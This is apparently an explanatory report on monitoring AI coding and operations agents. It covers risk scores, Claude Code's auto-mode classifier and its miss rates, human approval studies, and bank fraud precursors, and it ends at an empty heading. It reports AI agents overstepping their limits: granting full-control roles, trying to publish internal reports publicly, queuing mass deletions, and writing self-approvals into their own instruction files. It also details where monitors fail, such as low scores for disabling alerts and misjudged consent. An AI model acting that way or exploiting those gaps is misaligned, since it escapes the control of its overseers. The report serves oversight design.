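Meta now uses its risk score to decide which changes can skip human review, including changes written by AI. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, RADAR, which usually puts an AI-written change through three checks. Fixed rules exclude sensitive code, the risk score must be low enough, and a language model must find no sign of danger in the code. If any check fails, the change goes to a person.

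The permitted risk depends on the source of the change. Many AI-written changes come from "runbooks", which are preset prompts for a particular kind of task. An approved runbook can skip review for the half of its changes with the lowest scores if it has a good safety record, which includes 60 days without a production incident and a low rate of reversed changes. This record replaces the author's experience, which is hard to define for an agent. Other AI sources can skip review for the lowest-scoring 20% of changes, and the default for changes written by people is 5%. For a new project with no history, a monitor could start from the change alone, as *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) did in a case study at Prime Video.

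RADAR has reviewed more than 535,000 changes, and their rate of production incidents is one-fiftieth of the rate for other changes. Much of that gap probably comes from choosing safe changes. In the 2023 test, the half of changes that the language model scored as safest contained 11.5% of the incidents, so their incident rate was about one-eighth of the other half's. Comparing RADAR-reviewed changes with other changes therefore can't show how many incidents human reviewers would have prevented.

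### Catching mistakes before and during a rollout

Rex, the Microsoft system that found the missing firewall edit, studies months of past changes to learn which files engineers usually edit together, and it warns an engineer who edits only some of them. It doesn't use a risk score. Over 14 months in 360 code repositories, engineers made 4,926 changes after its suggestions. Mehta and colleagues don't know how many of these changes prevented an incident. The method suits careless omissions, such as an agent renaming a service without updating its firewall rules. It doesn't help when an agent deliberately switches off an alert, because there is no forgotten file to find.

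Another option is to apply a change to a few machines first and watch for problems. *Gandalf* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that does this for Microsoft's Azure cloud. The system compares crashes, restarts and failed requests with the time and place of each update, and stops updates that seem to be causing these problems. One part of the system checks the hour before and after an update. Another covers 30 days because some faults appear slowly, including one that surfaced more than 32 hours after an update.

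Over eight months of updates to the software that hosts customers' virtual machines, 92.4% of Gandalf's alarms were correct, and it missed no high-impact outages. These results are much better than those of predictions made in advance, as one would expect, since Gandalf can detect damage as it begins.

### The blast, novelty and coverage score

Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, a survey of agents that operate networks and cloud services, propose a simple score for a configuration change:

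Risk = *α* · Blast + *β* · Novelty + *γ* · (1 − Coverage)

Blast approximates how much the change could affect, such as the number of devices or services that depend on the setting.

Novelty measures how far the change is from patterns known to be safe. A company could compare the change with past ones, as the Royal Bank of Canada's new system does, or check whether anyone has made it before. *Look Before You Leap!* (2021) used the second check as one feature in its prediction model.

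Coverage measures how well tests exercise the settings and behaviour that the change touches, so 1 − Coverage is the untested part. The tests need to run the software because, as Sun, Cheng and colleagues point out, checking only a setting's value cannot detect a change that makes the code fail or breaks a hidden constraint.

The weights *α*, *β* and *γ* determine how much each term counts. Suppose every term runs from 0 to 1 and an agent proposes two changes. One renews the security certificate on all the company's web servers, a routine job with good tests. The other adds an unfamiliar filter to the billing database, which few services use and few tests cover.

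| | Certificate renewal | Billing filter |
|---|---|---|
| Blast | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Novelty | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Coverage | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Risk with equal weights (⅓ each) | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Risk with weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.66 | 0.39 |

If the monitor stops any change that scores above 0.5, it stops the billing filter and allows the certificate renewal under equal weights, but does the opposite under the second set of weights. If *β* and *γ* are equal and all three weights add up to 1, the two changes score the same when *α* = 0.5. The ranking therefore depends on whether the company worries more about widespread changes or about unfamiliar, untested ones.

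Bilal and colleagues do not specify the weights. Meta's logistic regression also starts from a weighted sum, but Meta fitted its weights to training data with almost 2,000 incidents. A company with only a few incidents would have to choose the weights by judgement, with the usual problems of adding unlike things together.

A change passes the proposed check only if it complies with written policy, passes technical verification, and has a score below a limit that depends on how much autonomy the agent has, so a low score cannot make up for breaking a policy.

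### Why outage records miss weakened safeguards

Switching off the audit alert would get a low risk score. Hardly anything depends on the alert, administrators have paused it before, and every test still passes. With a blast of 0.05, a novelty of 0.1 and a coverage of 0.9, equal weights give a risk of 0.08, far below the risk of either change in the table. A policy that audit alerts must stay on would block the change if someone had already written one.

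Estimating the terms from past data would not solve this. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) sensibly keeps blast, reversibility and uncertainty as separate numbers instead of adding them up. But its method estimates an action's blast based on which services slow down, produce errors or become overloaded within 60 seconds, and disabling an alert causes none of these. Gandalf's 30-day window has the same limitation, because Gandalf detects faults and a missing alert doesn't produce any.

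Incident reports can include security failures, as Meta's do, but only if someone discovers the failure and traces it to the change. Suppose an agent turns off sign-in logging in March and an attacker uses a stolen password in September. Without a sign-in log, the company might never discover the attack. If it did, an investigator would probably name the stolen password as the cause. Either way, the March change goes into the training data as harmless, and a model trained on enough such cases would learn that turning off logs is safe.

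Opening network access or dropping a sign-in requirement creates a similar problem, because harm occurs only if an attacker exploits the change, which may happen much later or never. These changes are also often tiny, so a model that relies on the size of a change and the number of files will give them a low risk score, although a record of past incidents in the same file might still raise it.

### Sorting settings by attack stage

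Security teams can instead ask how an attacker would benefit from a change. Many use MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of methods that attackers have used in real intrusions, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups methods by the attacker's aim, such as getting into a network, staying there or stealing data. These aims roughly correspond to stages of an attack, although attackers can skip or repeat stages.

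The same groups can describe settings that an agent might change:

| Change | Stage it can serve | How it helps an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Stop requiring a second proof of identity | Credential access and persistence | A stolen password is enough to get in, now and later. |
| Add another access key to an account | Persistence | The attacker can return after the owner changes the password. |
| Turn off cloud logs or an alert | Impairing defences | Nobody sees what the attacker does. |
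| Open a firewall to the whole internet | Impairing defences | The attacker can connect directly to a system that was shielded. |
| Forward a mailbox to an outside address | Collection | The attacker receives new messages without signing in again. |
| Disable backups | Impact | The company can't recover what the attacker deletes. |

A monitor can check whether an individual change impairs defences by comparing the setting before and after. Turning logging off impairs defences, whatever the product calls the setting and however few services depend on it. Anthropic's auto mode similarly has rules against weakening security.

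The monitor then needs to check what the safeguard protected, whether anything else still protects it, and when the safeguard will be restored. Pausing one alert for ten minutes of maintenance, with an automatic restart and a second log still running, is a small loss. Leaving the only record of administrator sign-ins switched off indefinitely is much worse, although both changes belong to the same stage.

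Stages also help a monitor connect changes that look unrelated. If an agent disables two-factor authentication on Monday, opens the firewall on Tuesday and turns off logging on Wednesday, an attacker can get in more easily and then work undetected. A monitor that checks each change only for outages would flag none of them.

This classification doesn't show how likely a change is to be part of an attack. The catalogue records that attackers have turned off logs, but not how often administrators do so for ordinary reasons. The stages also aren't ordered by severity. Disabling a test system's backups comes under "impact", but may matter far less than adding a key to the head administrator's account. A monitor can use the stage to decide what to investigate, but blocking every change that fits a stage would stop a lot of routine work.

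### Changes to the agent's own configuration

The agent's own settings include the tools it can use, the actions that need approval, the instructions it reads at the start of a session, its long-term memory and the model it runs on. Suppose a monitor keeps stopping the agent from connecting the reporting tool, and the agent then adds a note to its instruction file that the vendor's requests are already approved. The permission table stays the same and no service breaks, but the agent may now obey any message that appears to come from the vendor.

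A monitor should treat configuration changes as a separate class, partly because they can affect everything the agent does afterwards. A bad instruction can influence hundreds of later tasks, and a bad firewall rule exposes the systems behind it. A change may also remove the check that would have caught the next mistake. If an agent can switch off its own approval step, it only has to do so once to avoid all later approvals.

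Another reason is that past evidence about the agent may no longer apply. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies how far a company can use an agent's logs to assess a proposed change to it. The logs describe the old agent, so they are a poor guide to the new one if somebody has also changed a tool or replaced the model without declaring it. Under Meta's rule of 60 days without an incident, for example, if someone rewrites a runbook's prompt on day 61, the clean record covers only the old prompt. The monitor's false positive and miss rates may also have changed, because they were measured on an agent that behaved differently.

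To detect these changes, a monitor needs a record of how the agent was set up. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes an inventory with separate fields for an agent's tool permissions, autonomy, approval steps and the scope of its credentials. Standard software inventories have no dedicated fields for these. Comparing two versions of an agent's inventory would show that an approval step had disappeared. It would help less with the new line about the vendor, because someone would still have to work out what the changed instruction means.

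Memory is harder still, since agents may write to it constantly in the course of normal work. *MemSentry* (2026) scores changes to an agent's memory to detect "poisoning", in which an attacker plants harmful information for the agent to use later. The score adds up distrust of the source, the risk in the meaning of the text, the access involved, how far the damage could spread and the projected loss of security. It calculates the last of these from

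*δ* = security after the change − security before it.

If security falls from 0.8 to 0.5, *δ* is −0.3. The system multiplies the size of the loss by a constant and caps the result at 1, so with a constant of 2 the loss would contribute 0.6 before weighting. An improvement contributes zero, so it cannot offset the other risks. However, *δ* is a net figure, so if one memory entry tells the agent both to add a firewall rule and to ignore an alert, the gain from the rule could hide the loss from ignoring the alert. A monitor could avoid this by scoring the two instructions separately.

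The simplest protection is to keep the agent's permissions, standing instructions and approval rules, along with the monitor's settings, where the agent cannot edit them. The agent can propose a change, but a person or a separate system has to approve it. After an important change, the company should repeat its tests and let the agent build a new safety record before relaxing any checks.

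## Whether the action was asked for

Suppose the user asks for the reporting tool to take over running all four of the company's data stores, and the agent grants it the administrator role. The role, the holder and the reach gain are the same as before, but this time the user asked for the change. A score based on the action alone would be the same in both cases. Wu and colleagues make the same point about shell commands, noting that deleting a set of files can be the task in one project and a disaster in another.

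A monitor can bring the request into the calculation by subtracting it from the reach gain:

excess = reach gain − what the user authorised.

In the earlier example, the administrator role has a reach gain of 23 items, 12 for the tool and 11 for the contractor who maintains its code. If the user asked only for the tool to read billing data, 22 of those items are excess. If the user asked for the tool to have full control of all four data stores, only the contractor's 11 items are excess. The user may not have thought about the contractor, so a monitor could reasonably flag those 11 before the grant goes ahead.

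The subtraction itself is easy, but the monitor must first determine what the user authorised, which is much harder because people rarely say exactly what an agent may do.

### One operation in four contexts

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the decisions of guardrails (automated monitors) change with permission when the operation stays the same. Its benchmark, AuthorizationPairs, has 50 scenarios, each of which places a single operation, with the same amount and recipient, in two contexts that permit it and two that forbid it. For instance, a refund is permitted while an employee's delegated authority to make refunds is in force, and forbidden after someone revokes that authority. Three security experts independently labelled the 200 contexts and agreed unanimously on 186.

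A monitor that always allows or always blocks gets half the contexts wrong. Eight monitors judged the 160 contexts in the test set:

| Monitor | Forbidden operations allowed (of 80) | Permitted operations allowed (of 80) | No usable answer (of 160) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6 | 65 | 0 |
| NeMo self-check | 14 | 72 | 0 |
| Granite Guardian | 17 | 69 | 0 |
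| PolicyGuard | 47 | 46 | 67 |
| Nemotron | 58 | 76 | 12 |
| Qwen3Guard | 72 | 80 | 0 |

Qwen3Guard sorts text into fixed categories of harmful content, regardless of who authorised what. It is the closest of the eight to a score based on the action alone, and it let through nearly everything because a refund isn't harmful content.

The two perfect scores show that a language model can apply written permissions. Every context stated the policy and the evidence, which a user's one-line request does not. Jing and colleagues also tested 1,215 requests from public examples of formal access policies, where the policy software supplies the right answer. Qwen3.5-27B was correct on 99.1% of them. gpt-oss-safeguard-20b wrongly refused 174 of the 767 permitted requests, including an employee's request to see an expense she had submitted. Requiring both models to agree removed Qwen3.5-27B's only wrong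 approval, but it also blocked 171 permitted requests that Qwen3.5-27B had approved.

A monitor can also be broken even when it approves few harmful operations. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-9B for a detailed, structured answer, it allowed none of the 80 forbidden operations, but the system blocked 58 of them only because it couldn't read the model's answers. Only 10 of the 80 permitted operations went through. Forcing the answers into a fixed format raised that number to 71. No forbidden operations went through in that run, although later runs allowed up to six.

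### When nobody has stated the limits

Agents overstep much more often when the limits are unstated. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) compared pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt included a statement of what was authorised. Claude Code went out of scope in 17.1% of cases without this statement and in none with it.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) looked at more natural conversations. They took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one partway through, and had an AI play the user from there on. With three agents and three situations, this gave 900 continuations. In one situation the user asked only "how" and "why" questions, such as why a piece of code was slow, so any change the agent made was unrequested. Kimi K3 treated questions as instructions about twice as often as the next model. Overreach was mild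 on average for all three agents, between 1.4 and 1.5 on a scale from 1 to 10.

In another situation, which involved a protected file, the researchers added a standing instruction not to override the protection. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped overriding it entirely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did. Stating a limit therefore helps, but a monitor still has to check that the agent follows it.

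### How auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most requests for the user's approval with a check by a language model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. In the March 2026 version, each action went through these steps:

1. Auto mode allows actions that can't change anything, such as reading and searching files, and actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. It suspends rules so broad that they would exempt almost any command.
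2. It allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, calls to outside services and the launch of sub-agents. A fast first stage answers only yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
4. If the first stage flags the action, a second stage reads the same material again, reasons about it step by step and decides.
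5. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and can look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode turns to the user.

The classifier, which also runs the hand-off checks on sub-agents, sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't sway its decision. It also doesn't see the tools' results, because an attacker may have planted instructions in them. A separate filter checks the results for such instructions before the agent reads them. Without the tool results, the classifier can't always tell where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job", the agent may have looked up the job number or guessed it.

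Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. With the explanations and tool results included, it did worse on real cases of overreach. With only the tool calls, it had its lowest miss rate, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Leaving out the request therefore made the classifier stricter but no better at telling wanted actions from unwanted ones.

The classifier also gets more than 20 default rules about what to block, in four groups:

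- **Destroying or leaking data**, such as mass deletion of cloud storage or sending internal data outside the company.
- **Weakening security**, such as turning off logs, setting up lasting access or changing the agent's own permissions.
- **Crossing trust boundaries**, such as running code from an unknown source or sending data to a service the user never named.
- **Bypassing review or affecting others**, such as releasing software straight to customers or changing shared resources that the agent didn't create.

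An action that matches a rule can still go ahead if it fits a listed exception or the user authorised it. The classifier treats whatever the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, so it doesn't authorise a fix.

### Why the classifier missed real cases

Anthropic's March results show what each stage contributed:

| | Harmless actions flagged (10,000 real calls) | Overreaching actions missed (52 real cases) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic cases) |
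|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut false alarms to about a twentieth but more than doubled the share of overreach that got through. That may be a sensible trade for a tool that people use all day, though a company guarding its administrator roles might prefer the first row.

The 17% miss rate is about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it afterwards, so they don't include overreach that nobody noticed.

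In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a pull request, which is a proposed set of code changes. The classifier treated this as permission for a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. In other cases, it treated approval of one action as covering a later, similar one. A better estimate of the damage wouldn't have helped, because the classifier had already identified the action as dangerous. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

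### A harder test with ambiguous requests

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, ran the first independent evaluation of auto mode. They wrote 128 requests for routine work on computer systems. Each request made the user's aim clear but left the exact target, the extent or the level of risk unclear. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% (95% confidence interval 73.8% to 87.4%) of those that went beyond what the user had authorised.

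Part of the gap between 17% and 81% arises because the classifier did not check 36.8% of the actions, which were file edits of the kind that skip review. Among the 160 actions it did check, it missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and flagged 31.9% of the harmless ones. besthub.dev's summary of the study, *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, reports that auto mode blocked 27 unauthorised actions and missed 115. Together, these figures imply that about 51 of the missed actions skipped review and the classifier approved the other 64.

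If the classifier had reviewed everything and made mistakes at the same rate, the overall miss rate would have fallen only from 81% to about 70%. The choice of cases probably explains most of the remaining difference from Anthropic's result. Anthropic used cases that a person had recognised as overreach, while Ji and colleagues chose requests where consent was unclear, which the classifier already handled poorly. They attribute their result to a different workload and don't present it as contradicting Anthropic's.

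The labels are also open to doubt. According to besthub.dev, a Claude model judged each action and people checked its judgments. People can reasonably disagree about what a deliberately vague request allows, so the 81% depends on how the researchers read the requests.

The same summary reports a miss rate of 94.4% for actions on a single object and 77.6% for broader ones. The classifier seems to have reacted more to visible danger than to missing permission. This is a bad sign for authority changes, since giving the wrong person access to one folder looks ordinary. Auto mode also made only a modest difference in Wu and colleagues' test on SABER, although they used an OpenAI model as the classifier.

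### What has changed since March

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for customers on one plan. By November, it was the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. The March version used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its classifier, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

Most edits in the project folder still skip review, but the classifier now reviews changes to certain protected files. When the agent saves or uploads a set of changes, the classifier also checks whether they would leak secrets or expose more than before. It can read the project's standing instructions too. Before the agent runs a command that might discard unsaved work, the system checks whether there is any and tells the classifier the result.

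The rules on consent have become more explicit. Anthropic now sorts the classifier's rules into tiers:

- A "hard deny" blocks the action whatever the user says.
- A "soft deny" blocks it unless an exception applies or the user clearly asked for it.
- An "allow" rule makes an exception to a soft deny.
- Explicit intent overrides the remaining soft denies, but only if the user's message describes the exact action.

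Granting access to cloud systems or code repositories is on the default block list. To clear such a block, the user has to name both the type of action and whatever makes it dangerous. For the reporting tool, that would presumably mean naming the tool and the administrator role. An approval normally covers one action. A limit such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, although it can get lost when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a fixed rule for anything that must never happen.

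These changes target the mistakes about consent, but the newer tests measure other things. In August, Anthropic reported that the AI safety company Apollo Research had inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions, and that changes to the classifier had cut its miss rate on them from 12% to 7%. Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to hijack each of three Claude models through planted instructions. None succeeded with auto mode on. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against the latest models without such a safeguard, so the result is mostly due to the models themselves. Neither test repeats the earlier one on ambiguous requests, and it is still unknown how much the new consent rules help.

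### The administrator role

In a real case from Anthropic that resembles the billing example, the request was for read-only access, but Claude chose a role with full control over the cloud account. Auto mode blocked the action because the role went far beyond the request.

Anthropic describes two other blocked actions. When an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. In a long session, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress. After each block, Claude either found a safer way to continue or asked the user.

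The administrator case was relatively easy because the request said "read-only". If the user had written "sort out billing access", the classifier would have had to infer how much access that implies, and it does badly on such requests. It also needs the list of permissions in a role. The excess calculation could supply this, taking the permissions from the cloud provider's records and the limit from the user's message.

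This is a single success that the developer chose to publish. It shows that a capable agent can make this mistake and that a monitor can catch it, but not how often either happens.

### How well people check

The obvious alternative is to ask a person, which was Claude Code's default for most of its history. Anthropic put the share of prompts that users approve at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. These rates alone are weak evidence that users approve carelessly, because most prompts are for harmless actions. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a task, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands.

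To test this directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

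The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published figures give the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only six, or about 5%, of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed. Adding a reviewer like these testers after the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

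Testers also got worse as a session went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic sells the product, commissioned the study, and had decided to make auto mode the default. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so they were probably less careful than engineers working on their own company's systems. The commands were clearly dangerous, so the study tested attention more than judgment about consent. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused. Still, the gap is so large that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

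People did much better in a smaller study. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on each action themselves blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task needed.

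Several differences could explain the higher figure. The prompts described each action in plain language, the session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were ones to refuse. Anthropic's study had one bad command among many ordinary ones, which is closer to real use.

In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who had to approve each action let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. Only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The study counts both actions as overreach, but many of the 30 may have liked the idea of the call. A user who knowingly approves an action has authorised it, even if it wasn't part of the original task.

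### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two approaches in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. A model then graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One was for the severity of the harm:

- 0 is a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file.
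- 7 is damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database.
- 10 is irreversible harm to the whole company, such as leaking all its source code.

The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. This matters because some users do want a database deleted, and scoring by severity alone would count that deletion as a failure of the monitor.

At a severity of 7 or more, 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

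This is consistent with the experiment but is weaker evidence that auto mode prevents harm. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the safety systems flagged different kinds of sessions in the two modes. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

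### Asking people less often

If people tire, a monitor might do better by asking them fewer questions. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that every routine question uses up attention that people will need for a dangerous action, so the safest policy asks about fewer actions than it could. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a pattern that fits this among people who review code written by agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the share of reviews requesting changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. But they also took longer over their reviews, and some may have learned which agents to trust, so the trend isn't clear evidence of carelessness.

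The content of the approval prompt matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned approvals off altogether. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

Yan's study gives a reason to doubt that asking people fewer questions is enough. For one group, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. These participants answered far fewer prompts than those who reviewed every action themselves, yet they blocked slightly less of the overreach (53.9%). With only 18 actions to review, participants perhaps didn't have time to get tired.

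A third group wrote their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They did worst, blocking about 40% of the overreach. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action outside its task, they said yes two times out of three.

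## Account changes that precede bank fraud

People and language models both miss many harmful actions when they see little more than the request. A monitor would do better if it also used precursors, which are events that tend to come before a harm and may help to predict it. Banks have studied precursors for years because criminals who take over an account often change its settings before they steal from it.

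### How a thief takes over an account

The Federal Reserve's *Understanding Account Takeover Fraud*, a guide from the US central bank, describes how these thefts usually unfold. The thief first collects passwords and personal details, through fake emails, malicious software or data stolen from other companies. The attack on the account then has four steps:

1. **Access.** The thief tries stolen passwords automatically. If that fails, they may reset the password or take over the owner's phone number to receive security codes.
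2. **Reconnaissance.** They check the balance, the owner's usual payments and the transaction limits.
3. **Lockout.** They change the contact details, password or authentication settings, or register a device of their own.
4. **Theft.** They transfer the money or spend it. Some link the account to other accounts or wallets, so that the money can leave by several routes.

No money moves until the fourth step. Changing the contact details keeps the owner out and sends the bank's warnings to the thief. But an owner who can't log in will probably call the bank, so the thief has limited time after a lockout.

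Thieves can also choose amounts that look normal for the account, which makes the amount less useful as a warning. Avoiding every change to the account is harder, because they often need to intercept security codes or add a recipient for the money.

Fraud monitoring that waits for an unusual payment can respond too late. The Federal Reserve's *Considerations for Financial Institutions to Prevent and Detect Account Takeover Fraud* gives the example of a customer whose account normally pays out $1,000 a month. A $15,000 transfer to a new recipient triggers two rules, one for its size and one for its destination. The system marks the account as high-risk only after three more transfers of $5,000 each follow within half an hour, when $30,000 has already gone out. The guide advises banks to treat changes to contact details as high-risk events in their own right, consider asking for further proof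 of identity, and alert the customer.

Money is often hard to get back once it has left an account. FICO's *Non-Monetary Clicks Betray Fraudsters in Retail Banking* describes the theft of $1.5 million from a Californian escrow firm, which holds money for others during a sale. The firm recovered only $432,215 and had to close.

Every event that banks watch for this reason also has innocent explanations:

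| Event without an amount | How it can help a thief | Ordinary reason |
|---|---|---|
| New phone number or email address | Security codes and alerts go to the thief. | The customer has changed provider. |
| New postal address | A replacement card goes to the thief. | The customer has moved. |
| New password | The owner can't log in. | The customer forgot the old one. |
| New device | The thief can return and approve payments. | The customer has bought a phone. |
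| New payee | The thief has somewhere to send the money. | The customer has a new landlord. |
| Added user | A second person can use the account. | A couple share their finances. |
| Higher spending limit | The thief can take more at once. | The customer is buying a car. |

### What these events add to detection

A bank can check an account change when it happens, or record it and use it to judge a later payment. With the second option, the bank doesn't have to assign a monetary value to a change such as a new phone number. Suppose a €500 payment normally has a 1% chance of being fraudulent, for an expected loss of €5. If checking it costs €10, the bank should let it through. But if the customer registered a new device and added the payee ten minutes earlier, the chance might be 10%. The expected loss is then €50, and the bank should check the payment.

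A bank's fraud monitor uses a new device or payee to update the probability that a later payment is fraudulent. It takes the amount from the payment, so it never has to assign one to the device or payee. A monitor for AI agents can rarely do this, because a permission grant usually isn't followed by a payment.

FICO, an American company that sells fraud-detection models to banks, is the only source here that gives a figure for how much these events alone improve fraud detection. Its undated post is probably from 2014, because it includes a loss estimate for that year and a forecast for 2015. FICO added events such as balance enquiries, statement downloads, new payees, requests for overdraft protection and added users to models for two international banks, and the "account detection rate" rose by 10% at a 1% "account false positive" level.

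FICO doesn't say whether that 10% is relative or in percentage points. If the older models caught half of the affected accounts, the new ones would catch 55% if the gain is relative and 60% if it is in percentage points. FICO also had a commercial reason to publish a good result, since it had launched a model for online bank payments in early 2013, according to its *Rise in E-Payments Fraud Demands New Analytics*. The figure is reasonable evidence that monitoring events without an amount helps detect fraud, but it is a poor guide to the size of the improvement.

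*PRAGMA* (Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2026) is a newer and much larger study from the financial company Revolut. It describes a model trained on 24 billion events from 26 million customer records, including payments, trades, messages and movements around the app. The model stores each event as a time and a set of labelled values. Payments include a value for the amount, and events without an amount omit it, so the model can read both kinds in one sequence.

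In fraud detection, the largest version had 64.7% higher recall (the share of frauds caught) and 16.7% higher precision (the share of alarms that are correct) than an older model built for that task. These gains are relative, so if the older model had caught 30% of frauds, the new one would catch about 49%. Revolut doesn't disclose the actual rates. The study also doesn't include a test of the model without the app events, so some or all of the gain could come from better analysis of payments.

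Another of its tests compared the smallest version of the model with one that saw only the events and none of the customer's profile, such as the type of plan, the region and how long ago the customer first added money. Including the profile raised precision by 46.8% and recall by 85.6%. This suggests that a model should judge an account change against what is normal for that kind of account. The same probably applies to agents, since adding an administrator to a test system matters less than adding one to a payroll system.

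### Order and timing

A US federal regulation on payment cards applies when two ordinary requests arrive in a particular order. Under *Identity Theft Rules* (eCFR, 2007), if a card issuer receives a change of address and then a request for an additional or replacement card, it must check the new address before sending the card. The rule covers card requests made during at least the first 30 days after the issuer receives the address change. To check the address, the issuer can notify the cardholder at the old address or through a previously agreed channel and give them an easy way to report a false change, or it can use another method from its identity-theft programme.

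This version of the rule, current in August 2026, applies to card issuers under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction. The banking title of the Code of Federal Regulations contains a matching rule.

An address change followed by a card request tells a bank more about possible fraud than either request alone. As an invented example, suppose a bank receives 20,000 address changes in a month, and thieves make 20 of them. If the bank raised an alarm at every change, one alarm in 1,000 would be correct. Now suppose 400 of these changes are followed by a card request within 30 days, including ten of those made by thieves. If the bank raised an alarm only in these cases, one alarm in 40 would be correct. The bank would make 400 checks instead of 20,000, but it would miss the ten thieves who used the new address for something else.

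The order matters because if somebody requests a card and changes the address a week later, the card has probably already gone to the old address. The rule also lets an issuer check the address when it changes, before any card request arrives. This requires more checks but protects against other uses of a false address.

The regulation's list of warning signs includes a request for a new phone or an added user soon after a change of address, sudden use of a long-inactive account, and mail that keeps coming back as undeliverable while payments continue. Each sign is a mismatch between two facts that would not be suspicious alone.

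A fixed window such as 30 days treats a request after ten minutes like one after three weeks. Revolut's model keeps the difference by measuring how many seconds, *t*, separate each event from the latest one. It then converts the gap with

time value = 8 × ln(1 + *t* ÷ 8),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A gap of one minute gives a value of about 17, an hour 49, a day 74 and 30 days 102. The step from a minute to an hour is therefore larger than the step from a day to a month. A model can learn that a payee added a minute before a transfer differs from one added an hour before, without treating the 29th day as very different from the 30th.

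The record of a change may also reach the fraud model after the payment it should have helped flag. Ostroukhov and colleagues tested the effect of such delays by hiding the most recent events, over a window long enough to cover 99.9% of observed delays. Precision and recall for fraud each fell by no more than 0.2%. That is reassuring for Revolut, but a monitor with slower logs could easily miss a grant that one agent made seconds before another used it.

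A cluster of events across many accounts can also be a warning sign. *An Autonomous AI Security Agent for Banking* (2026) describes a system that raises an alarm if more than 15 password-reset requests come from the same city within ten minutes. Although a single reset is routine, a burst may mean that a program is trying a list of stolen passwords. The limit would need to be adjusted for the bank and the city, since 15 requests in ten minutes could be normal for a large bank in a capital city.

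### Stronger checks on risky changes

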